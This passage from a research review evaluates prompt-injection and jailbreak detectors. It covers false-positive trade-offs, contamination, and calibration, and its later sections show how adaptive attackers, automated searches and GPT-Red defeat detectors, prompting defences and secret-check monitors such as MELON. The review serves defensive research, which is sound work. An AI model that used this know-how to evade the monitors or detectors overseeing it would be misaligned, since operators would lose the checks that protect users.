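Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *False Sense of Security* that probes rely on surface features. Their probes were more than 98 percent accurate on random splits, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request and keep the grammar, so that a request for instructions to make a bomb became one for instructions to make bread. A probe that detected harm would not flag these requests. The probes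 flagged 64 to 79 percent of those from two well-known collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests, the probes flagged at most 17 percent of them, so the original phrasing had caused most of the false alarms.

Each of these probes was trained on only one harmful and one harmless dataset, so it could have learned to tell the two apart by features unrelated to harm. On unseen harmful datasets, the probes caught between 0 and 43 percent of requests, far less than Fomin's probes, which were trained on a broader pool of data.

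### Detection rates by kind of attack

Fomin also compared the Llama probe, always tested on datasets it was not trained on, with three detectors that read text: Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3, and Llama-3.1-8B prompted to act as a judge.

| Kind of attack | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Judge | Probe, threshold 0.5 | Probe, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 69.7% | 64.7% |
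| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 71.2% | 59.5% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Injections in an agent's tool results | not testable | not testable | 21.5% | 99.2% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to extract a secret | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 79.2% | 68.7% |
| Datasets that mix several kinds | 54.5% | 38.8% | 73.8% | 83.3% | 74.9% |
| **False-positive rate** | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 3.7% |

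Llama Guard 3 is good at recognising harmful requests, the task it was built for, but poor at other tasks. The probe performs more evenly across tasks but raises more false alarms than Prompt Guard 2. When its threshold was adjusted to match Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, the probe caught 20.5 percent of indirect injections, compared with 37.3 percent for Prompt Guard 2. This comparison may still be unfair to the probe, because the other detectors may have been trained on some of these datasets.

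Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on attempts to extract a secret looks suspicious. All of those prompts come from Mosscap and the small dataset merged with it, and HiddenLayer reports that some of the players' messages are harmless. If so, a good detector should let a few through. Prompt Guard 2 may have reacted to the system prompt included with every message, which orders the model never to reveal the password.

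### Why the wording of a judge's instructions matters

The judge caught only 7.1 percent of indirect injections in that comparison. Fomin then tried four versions of the judge's instructions on 10,054 prompts from three injection datasets and three harmless ones.

| Instructions to the judge | Injections caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short request for a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
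| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The prompt's wording affects both what the judge counts as an attack and how readily it flags a text. As in BELLS-O, a judge prompted only to decide whether a text is safe tends to miss injections that request something innocuous. Naming indirect injection in the prompt doubled the detection rate and lowered false alarms, as one would expect from a clearer definition.

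The security-analyst version seems mainly to have made the judge more likely to flag any input. The judge flagged 91.1 percent of BIPIA's harmless emails, so its 93 percent detection rate is poor evidence that it could distinguish emails with injections from emails without them.

Fomin's judge gave only one-word verdicts, but Biswas obtained a score from a similar judge by reading the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". Some injections change how a model answers, for example by making it reply in another language. The judge usually scored these injections higher than harmless documents, with an AUROC of 0.909. But it gave nearly everything in a document a low score, so it missed 80.5 percent of the injections at a threshold chosen on standalone prompts.

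### Newly written prompts

Leave-one-dataset-out testing requires retraining the detector, which an outsider usually cannot do. An outsider can instead write new prompts, which no detector can have trained on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are language models fine-tuned as detectors, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The first two columns below give accuracy, and the last gives the false-positive rate on all the harmless prompts.

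| Model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 8.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 35.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |

The public set includes 500 harmless prompts and the new set only ten, but this difference does not explain Qwen3Guard's fall. Young's totals imply that it caught about 90 percent of the attacks in the public set and between 29 and 36 percent of those in the new set.

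Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, and Young suggests that it may therefore be a better choice where new attacks are likely. But the two models with the smallest losses each flagged about a third of harmless prompts, and a detector that flags that many will catch a fair number of new attacks whatever they contain. In 11.1 percent of cases, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also answered the prompt instead of judging it.

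With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points. That is far too small to explain a fall of 57 points, but it is larger than Granite's fall.

The labels are a bigger problem. Young's examples include a customer who asks for a refund after the deadline because of a death in the family, and an apprentice who asks how lockpicking works. A detector meant to block dangerous content could reasonably pass both. The ten models did worst on 28 requests in business language, where 96.8 percent of their verdicts were counted as wrong. One of these requests asks what a company does to detect tampering with its machinery, which a safety auditor might also ask. Young reports that the people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but the detectors' developers may label them differently.

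### Contamination, shortcuts or harder attacks

At least three things could explain why a detector performs worse on new prompts than on familiar ones. Its training data may have contained the familiar test prompts or close copies of them (contamination). It may have learned shortcuts, which are features that accompany attacks in its training datasets but not elsewhere. Or the new attacks may be harder for any detector to catch. Young's results fit all three explanations, and Young acknowledges that the paper cannot prove contamination.

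The best evidence about contamination would come from comparing attacks that were in a detector's training data with similar attacks that were not. Liu did this for PIGuard, whose developers have published their training data. It contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but only as short standalone prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside tool results from a simulated shop. PIGuard caught 52.1 percent of inputs with instructions it had trained on and 55.8 percent of those with instructions it had not, so familiarity with the wording did not help. (The second group has only nine instructions, which makes the comparison rough.)

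The form of the training inputs mattered more. PIGuard's training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, and it had the highest detection rate on BIPIA. A detector from Horizon-Labs, trained on inputs like those an agent receives, caught 82.2 percent of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in the simulated shop, but only 37.7 percent of those in BIPIA. Liu found no overlap between the Horizon-Labs detector's training data and any of these benchmarks, but the search could find only exact copies.

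A sudden collapse in a detector's score doesn't prove contamination either. Neves and colleagues found that a ProtectAI detector had a perfect F1 on their own 50 prompts and an F1 of zero on the 200 from JailbreakBench, and concluded that it had memorised public attacks. But the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench are plain requests with no injection. Fomin found that the same detector caught none of the plain harmful requests and 73.6 percent of the jailbreaks, so it was probably doing a different task from the one JailbreakBench measured.

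A test for shortcuts changes an input's wording or surroundings but keeps its purpose the same, as Wang, Wei and colleagues did with their bread requests. BELLS-O did this by rewriting synthetic prompts, which lowered one model's result by three points. Biswas tested injections by presenting instructions with harmful or innocuous wording, each both alone and inside a document. Prompt Guard 2 gave innocuous instructions an average score of 0.001 alone and 0.005 in a document, and harmful ones 0.105 alone and 0.072 in a document. It therefore responded to harmful wording but barely to the presence of an instruction in a document. ProtectAI's detector gave innocuous instructions 0.523 alone but only 0.070 in a document. Meaningless filler of the same length did not lower the score, so the ordinary text around the instruction caused the drop.

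Testing whether new attacks are harder to detect requires new prompts, both plain and disguised, and BELLS-O supplies the plain ones. About 60 percent of its harmful requests were new, and Qwen3Guard missed only about 5 percent of the whole set. Even if all the misses were new requests, it caught more than nine in ten of the new ones. Novelty alone therefore did not cause Qwen3Guard to miss many requests, and its drop in performance in Young's test is probably due more to the professional framing and the disputable labels.

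Detectors do not always fail on a new source. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a detector trained with one company's emails as its harmless text kept an AUROC of at least 0.9996 on other collections when the kind of attack stayed the same and every text was cut to 100 words. In *BASIS* (2026), a probe trained on one of six types of injection scored every injection of the other five types above every harmless input, but all six types came from the same benchmark, so the probe may have relied on features they shared.

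Better test sets could separate these explanations more clearly. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) introduces a dataset that controls where an injection appears and which suspicious words surround it, and keeps whole types of attack out of training. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) combines leave-one-dataset-out testing with a search for near-duplicates, which can reveal contamination, and a paraphrase test, which can expose a reliance on wording. It also includes a control in which the classifier is trained on random labels; if a classifier trained that way still scores well, the test itself is flawed.

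None of the gaps described here involved an attacker who studied the detector and adapted to it. Fomin cautions that even a detector that performs equally well on familiar and unfamiliar datasets could fail against attacks designed to evade it.

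## How much is caught when false alarms must be rare?

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts a day and one in a thousand is an attack. A detector that catches 80 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless prompts will raise 800 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 7 percent of its alarms are real. If the false-positive rate were 0.1 percent and the detection rate stayed the same, there would be 999 false alarms, and about 44 percent of all alarms would be real. In general, if π is the share of prompts that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate:

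share of alarms that are real = π*d* / ( π*d* + (1 − π)*f* )

When attacks are this rare, a better detection rate hardly raises the share of alarms that come from real attacks. Catching every attack at a 1 percent false-positive rate would raise that share only from 7 to 9 percent.

The share of attacks in the traffic matters just as much, and test sets usually contain far more attacks than real traffic does. *PIDS-Bench* applies the same calculation to a detector with an F1 above 0.98. If one prompt in ten were an attack, 89 percent of the detector's alarms would be real. That share would fall to 43 percent if one prompt in a hundred were an attack, and to 7 percent if one in a thousand were.

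In the first example, a service that blocks every prompt the detector flags would wrongly refuse about 10,000 prompts a day. If staff reviewed the alarms instead, at two minutes each, the work would take about 360 staff hours a day. An operator can raise the threshold to avoid this, but the detector will then miss more attacks.

### PromptShield and the cost of a strict threshold

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, designed an injection detector for very low false-positive rates. They pointed out that ordinary chat messages make up much of a model provider's traffic but almost never contain an injection, because users have little reason to attack themselves. They therefore included many harmless chats in the training data. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 examples and tested it on about 24,000 from other datasets. The last column below applies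 the formula above to their results.

| False-positive rate | Injections caught | Real alarms, if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 49% |

The detector's AUROC was 0.998, but it missed more than half of the injections at the strictest setting. It still did much better than the earlier detectors in the comparison. The best of those, Meta's Prompt Guard, caught 9.4 percent of injections at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Meta had reported that Prompt Guard caught 71 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, but on Jacob and colleagues' data it caught 12.8 percent at that rate. They had to raise its threshold from 0.5 to 0.99988 to bring false positives down to 1 percent.

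Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the test data, which they later regretted because an operator cannot do this. The figure for 0.05 percent is imprecise because it is based on at most a dozen false alarms. Much of the improvement came from using a larger model. A version with 184 million parameters, closer to the size of most filters, caught 43.2 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. More training data also helped at the 1 percent rate, but at 0.05 percent the large model did no better with 20,000 examples than with 5,000.

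### Setting the threshold on real prompts

An operator has to set the threshold before the traffic arrives. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested how well thresholds carry over from curated prompts to real ones. They used four detectors that read a model's internal state:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples.
- GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how training on the prompt would change the model.
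- HiddenDetect looks for signs in the activations that the model is inclined to refuse.
- The fourth is a linear probe.

They added perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, as a baseline. They tested all five on four open chat models and twelve families of published jailbreaks.

For a false-positive budget α, they set the threshold τ from a set *C* of harmless prompts:

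τ = Q₁₋α ( { *s*(*x*) : *x* in *C* } )

Here *s*(*x*) is the detector's score for prompt *x*, and Q₁₋α is the score that a share α of the prompts in *C* exceed. If *C* has 200 prompts and α is 5 percent, the ten highest-scoring prompts lie above the threshold. This threshold fixes the false-positive rate on *C*, but prompts outside *C* may score higher.

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5 percent false-positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. When they applied those thresholds to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, MTK's false-positive rate was between 11.6 and 27.2 percent, depending on the model. On WildChat, another collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5 percent. With so few calibration prompts, chance could explain rates up to about 9 percent, but most of the results on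 ToxicChat were higher. MTK's false-positive rate was lower when the team calibrated it on equally few prompts from ToxicChat, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number.

Setting the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms close to the budget, but the detectors then caught far fewer attacks:

| Detector and model | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
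|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama 2 | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| MTK, Llama 3 | 11.6% | 93.3% | 74.2% |
| Linear probe, Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |
| GradSafe, Mistral | 30.4% | 75.4% | 35.0% |

A developer who calibrated MTK for Llama 2 on curated prompts could therefore report that it catches 96.5 percent of attacks at a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent. On real prompts, catching the same share of attacks would mean nearly five times as many false alarms.

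In *SALLIE* (2026), a detector built on Google's Gemma model was limited to 0.1 percent false positives on validation data but reached 6 percent on the text in the test set. Small calibration sets add further uncertainty. *PVDetector* (2026) used 100 harmless queries to set thresholds for at most 1 percent false positives. A detector that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless queries overall would still flag no more than one in a sample of 100 about a fifth of the time. A tester would need about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that a fixed threshold keeps the false-positive rate below 0.1 percent.

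### Why a high AUROC can hide missed attacks

Tehabsim and colleagues also tested a budget of 1 percent, which they consider closer to what a deployed system needs. These are the results for Llama 2, with thresholds from real prompts and detection averaged over the twelve families:

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Caught at a 1% budget | Caught at a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
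| GradSafe | 0.937 | 22.0% | 69.7% |
| MTK | 0.935 | 12.5% | 57.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 7.9% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity | 0.574 | 17.1% | 25.2% |

Perplexity has an AUROC only slightly better than guessing, yet it caught more attacks than MTK when false alarms were limited to 1 percent of harmless prompts. It gives extreme scores to a few kinds of jailbreak that contain strange text, but is of little use against the rest. MTK ranks most attacks fairly high, but seldom above 99 percent of harmless prompts, which is necessary to catch them within that limit.

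With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the highest average detection rate for any detector that reads internal states was 41.6 percent across the four models, reached by the linear probe on Llama 3. MTK had the highest mean AUROC on that model, 0.962, but caught only 17.4 percent of attacks.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks when false alarms must be rare. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA, a family of jailbreaks that add a computer-optimised suffix to a harmful request. It caught 11.4 percent of these attacks when the false-alarm rate was capped at 5 percent, and none when it was capped at 1 percent.

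Both figures are possible because the SAA attacks all had nearly the same score as each other. An AUROC of 0.942 means that, on average, 5.8 percent of harmless prompts scored higher than an SAA attack, so a threshold that flags only about 5 percent of harmless prompts lies above most of the attacks. When the false-positive rate on real prompts rose from 5.4 to 7.6 percent, detection of SAA rose from 11.4 to 100 percent.

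The suffix seems to lower the score. The team built a larger set with 850 different harmful requests, and MTK on Llama 2 caught 11.2 percent of them with the suffix and 93.5 percent without it.

### Changing the reference examples

MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with 1,600 stored examples, half of them harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether including examples of a missed attack, SAA, would help MTK detect it. They replaced 200 of the harmful examples with prompts shaped like SAA, none of which appeared in the test, and recalculated the threshold for a 5 percent budget. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. Each cell below gives the detection rate for SAA, followed by the average for the other eleven families.

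| Model | Original examples | Control | SAA-shaped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.0% / 55.5% | 70.6% / 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% / 78.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 100% / 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% / 56.3% | 0.9% / 55.9% | 100% / 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% / 47.2% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new examples raised detection of SAA from almost nothing to 100 percent and lowered detection of the other families by about 6 to 7 percentage points. The control had almost no effect on these two models, so the SAA-shaped examples caused both changes. On Llama 2, detection of the other families fell about as much in the control, so the decline probably has little to do with SAA. On Mistral, the new examples made MTK catch fewer SAA attacks than before and miss most attacks from the other families.

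Detection can depend heavily on which examples are randomly chosen for storage. When the team redrew the stored examples on Mistral and kept the test prompts fixed, detection of SAA ranged from 0 to 100 percent. A developer who adds examples after each new attack therefore has to retest the detector on all the earlier attacks.

The four models date from 2023 and 2024 and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to current frontier models. The attacks were already published, and nobody adapted them to the detectors. The team had to modify HiddenDetect, and GradSafe on three of the models, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the methods. A missed attack did not necessarily do harm. When the team checked 40 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only three contained help that someone could act on.

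### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Particular words trigger some false alarms. ProtectAI's detector flagged a question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code, because "ignore" is common in injections. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) calls this over-defence and introduces a test set, NotInject, to measure it.

They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words, and people checked that they were safe. The attacks in the last column come from two other benchmarks.

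| Detector | Harmless NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector, later renamed PIGuard. To find words that triggered false alarms, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences with these tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the detector on those sentences. The share of NotInject sentences it flagged fell from 35.7 to 12.7 percent, and it caught slightly more attacks.

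However, the same model wrote the new training sentences and the test sentences, in much the same way. The *PIDS-Bench* results suggest that this kind of training may not help with prompts from other sources. The team's detector flagged 1.2 percent of ordinary harmless prompts in the main test. It also flagged 31.4 percent of 872 harmless prompts from public collections about security, AI instructions and similar topics, and 48.1 percent of 600 such prompts that the team wrote. Adding 419 harmless examples of this kind to the training data reduced the rate to 0.1 percent on the team's own prompts, but only to 31.0 percent on the public ones. The team did not try adding examples from the public collections.

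A stricter threshold did not solve the problem, because the detector gave many of these prompts scores above 0.9. At the best threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or more, the detector still flagged 22.6 percent of the public prompts. Vocabulary explains part of this, since a simple keyword filter that caught only 3.5 percent of attacks flagged 22.9 percent of the harmless security prompts. The detector also flagged prompts more often if they asked the model to play a role or run a command. These prompts are a stress test, so the rates would be much lower in most traffic, but a help desk for programmers could see many prompts like them.

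Newer detectors do better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one suspicious word and 3.5 percent of those with three, while IBM's Granite detector flagged 1.8 and 10.6 percent. A low false-alarm rate on NotInject is useful only if the detector also catches attacks. Google's ShieldGemma flagged none of the sentences, but its smallest version caught only 18.3 percent of plain harmful requests in BELLS-O.

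### False alarms in agents and long documents

For an agent, one false alarm can stop a whole task. Liu collected 339 harmless tool results from 97 simulated tasks in AgentDojo and ran each detector on them at its default threshold. PIGuard flagged 29.5 percent of the results, including a message confirming a password change, and would have interrupted 59.8 percent of the tasks. In BELLS-O, it had flagged only 0.3 percent of the harmless prompts in the injection tests.

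False alarm rates on ordinary text poorly predicted false alarm rates on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5 percent of web pages and 1.2 percent of emails, but 30.1 percent of tool results from AgentDojo and 66.9 percent of those from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one of these two agent benchmarks usually did so on the other, so an operator can learn a lot about a detector's false alarm rate by testing it on harmless results from similar tools.

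Some recent detectors raise few false alarms. The first Prompt Guard flagged 31.9 percent of the harmless AgentDojo results, while the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6 percent or less. With thresholds set for 1 percent false positives, the Prompt Guard 2 versions caught between 58 and 69 percent of the injections on the two agent benchmarks. The Horizon-Labs detector caught more injections on both benchmarks and flagged at most 0.7 percent of their harmless results at its default threshold. Liu chose the 1 percent thresholds using the same harmless results as the test, which favours the detectors.

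Long documents create a similar difficulty because many detectors read them in short pieces, or windows, and flag the document if any window looks suspicious. If each window has a false-positive rate *p* and errors in different windows are independent, the rate for a document with *N* windows is:

document false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, a 2,000-word document has 402 windows, so a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 percent per window would flag 98 percent of harmless documents of that length. Keeping the rate at 1 percent per document would require a rate of about 0.0025 percent per window. Real windows overlap and their errors are related, so the true figures would be less extreme. But the problem also appears in practice. *PIShield* (2025) reports extremely high false-positive rates on long texts for several detectors, though not for its own.

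### What false-positive rates deployers accept

Few companies publish the false-positive rate they would accept. Jacob and colleagues doubted that any model provider would want to block 3 percent of harmless use. Readers cannot infer the rate Google would tolerate from the weights that Kramár and colleagues used to set thresholds for its Gemini probes. Anthropic has published refusal rates for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content.

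Anthropic has also measured false alarms in Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent used to ask for permission before most actions, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users grew tired of the requests and stopped reading them closely. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether an action can go ahead. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), the classifier's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of 10,000 real actions, and the full system flagged 0.4 percent. Reducing false alarms also raised the share of simulated data leaks that the system missed, from 1.8 to 5.7 percent.

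This classifier judges an agent's actions and does not look for injected text, so its accuracy cannot be compared directly with that of the detectors above. But Anthropic later made auto mode the default on several plans, which suggests it found a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.4 percent acceptable. The detectors in *Beyond AUROC* missed most attacks even at a looser limit of 1 percent.

Users may also stop paying attention when nearly every alarm is false. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of its requests to carry out a single action. Most of those requests may well be harmless, so the low rate does not prove that users are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off.

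## What happens when attackers adapt to the defence?

Attackers can rewrite a detected message and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, released in October 2025 and published at USENIX Security 2026, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against attackers who did this, and most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time. Attackers with less access and a smaller budget do worse, but they still beat many defences that had seemed nearly perfect against fixed attacks. The defences that have held up best either restrict what an agent may do or train the model against an attacker that keeps improving.

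### Why the strongest attacker matters

A static test measures how often a fixed attack works. An operator needs to know whether someone can find an attack that works, because that person can then reuse it or share it. Take *N* scenarios, each with a task for the agent and an action that the attacker wants. Let *w*(*a*, *s*) be 1 if attack *a* works in scenario *s* and 0 if it does not. Then:

static rate = (1/*N*) Σ *w*(*a*₀, *s*)

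adaptive rate = (1/*N*) Σ max { *w*(*a*, *s*) : *a* in *A* }

Here *a*₀ is the fixed attack and *A* contains every attack the attacker tries in that scenario. A larger budget adds attacks to *A*, so it can raise the adaptive rate but cannot lower it. The rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the budget.

An attacker needs only one attack that works, so a defence can stop the average attack and still fail against the best one. On one task in a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, contestants attacked an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode. Without a defence, 11.1 percent of their submissions succeeded. With a defence called MELON, 0.4 percent did.

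Security engineers also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because designs leak and anyone can download and study detectors such as Prompt Guard. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. A defence-adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs attacks against it, while an iterative-adaptive attacker sends an attack, observes the result and revises the attack. Some attackers do both, but a paper that reports "adaptive" results may have tested only one.

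Researchers had already learned to distrust fixed tests by studying adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered to make a classifier mislabel them. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *AutoDojo* that many image defences reported high robustness to fixed attacks, then failed in 2018 when researchers adapted the attacks to them. In 2020 another team broke thirteen defences whose developers had already used adaptive tests, so even an adaptive test proves little if its attacker is weak.

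Adding a detector did not solve the problem for image classifiers, because attackers could fool both at once. Training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. According to Nasr and colleagues, training gave meaningful protection only when new attacks were generated throughout, and only against the kinds of attack it included.

Defences for language models are harder to test than defences for image classifiers. Attack algorithms that needed little compute could break image defences better than any person. The best-known attack algorithm for language models needs about 256,000 queries to produce a 20-token string, and skilled people often do better by trial and error. A language-model defence can therefore pass an automated test simply because the algorithm is weak.

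### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues divided the defences into four groups. Prompting defences add text that marks what the model should trust or repeats the user's request. Training defences fine-tune the model on attacks. The third group is detectors. The fourth is secret-knowledge defences, which run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly cannot anticipate. For example, MELON reruns the agent without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions.

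The team chose the attack it thought most likely to beat each defence. For most of the injection defences, an automated search ran for up to 800 attempts per scenario. It had access to the agent's responses and, where there was a detector, its verdict and confidence score. For the other defences, the team trained an attacking model by trial and error. Only one defence, a prompting method called RPO, also faced an attack that needs the model's weights. More than 500 people joined the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but the organisers did not tell them whether a defence was in place.

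| Defence | Group | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Prompt Guard | Detector | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% |
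| MELON, attacker unaware of it | Secret knowledge | 23% | 76% |
| MELON, attacker knows its design | Secret knowledge | 23% | 95% |

(The detectors protected an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. MELON protected one running Llama 3.3 70B.)

The remaining four defences did no better. Adaptive attacks succeeded 96 to 98 percent of the time against RPO and 100 percent of the time against Circuit Breakers, a training defence against jailbreaks. They also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, which is also a training defence, and against Data Sentinel, which relies on a secret.

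The 1 percent figure for the prompting defences depends heavily on the underlying model. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attacks succeeded in 28 percent of scenarios with Spotlighting and 30 percent without it, so Spotlighting gave that model almost no protection even before the attacker adapted.

Other teams have found similar weaknesses. *Beyond Pattern Matching* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat each of the eight injection defences tested more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7 percent for the fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for the adaptive ones.

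### What the success rates measure

The success rates in the table cannot be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues tested jailbreak defences on requests for harmful content and most injection defences on simulated office and travel tasks, and they used different attack methods. The 100 percent for Circuit Breakers and the 96 percent for MetaSecAlign therefore measure different things, and the team warns against comparing such figures.

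The rates for detectors also depend on the model behind them, because an attack had to work on the agent as well as evade the detector. The next table gives results for two models, along with the median number of attempts the search made before its first success and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Detector or check | Adaptive success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive success, GPT-5 Mini | Median attempts, Gemini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
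|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 94% | 75% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 20 | 58% |

(The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded.)

The search failed against GPT-5 Mini in a quarter of scenarios without any detector, and adding Prompt Guard made no difference. PIGuard, which caught about 92 percent of injections in BELLS-O, lowered the search's success rate by 29 points on Gemini and 26 on GPT-5 Mini. The 71 percent figure for PIGuard is the share of scenarios in which the search found at least one text that PIGuard passed and the agent obeyed, not the share of attacks that PIGuard misses.

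PIGuard offered some resistance, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues question whether the detectors would keep their small gains if an operator tuned them to raise fewer false alarms.

### People and automated attackers

The contestants and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them. This comparison favours the contestants, since hundreds of them may have attempted a scenario that the search attempted once. Only three contestants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

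Automated attackers have since improved, so a defence that survived the automated searches of 2025 may not survive newer attackers. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that OpenAI trained to find attacks by playing against many defending models. They tested it on scenarios from a later human contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the human attackers when it wrote a single attack for each scenario, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the humans did. The team cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

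### Learning from earlier replies

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, uses a benchmark of 21 scenarios to measure how much an attacker gains from seeing the defender's replies. In each scenario, a model has a task such as protecting a secret or judging a document fairly. Three models played both attacker and defender, for a total of 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and remembered all of them, while the defender started afresh each round.

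| Defender | Attacks that succeeded in round 1 | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3 to 19.0 percent.)

More attempts would help even an attacker who learned nothing from them. To isolate the effect of learning, the team gave two attackers 15 attempts each but showed only one of them its earlier attempts and the replies. On three scenarios, that attacker won 13 of 36 contests and the other won none. The sample is small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

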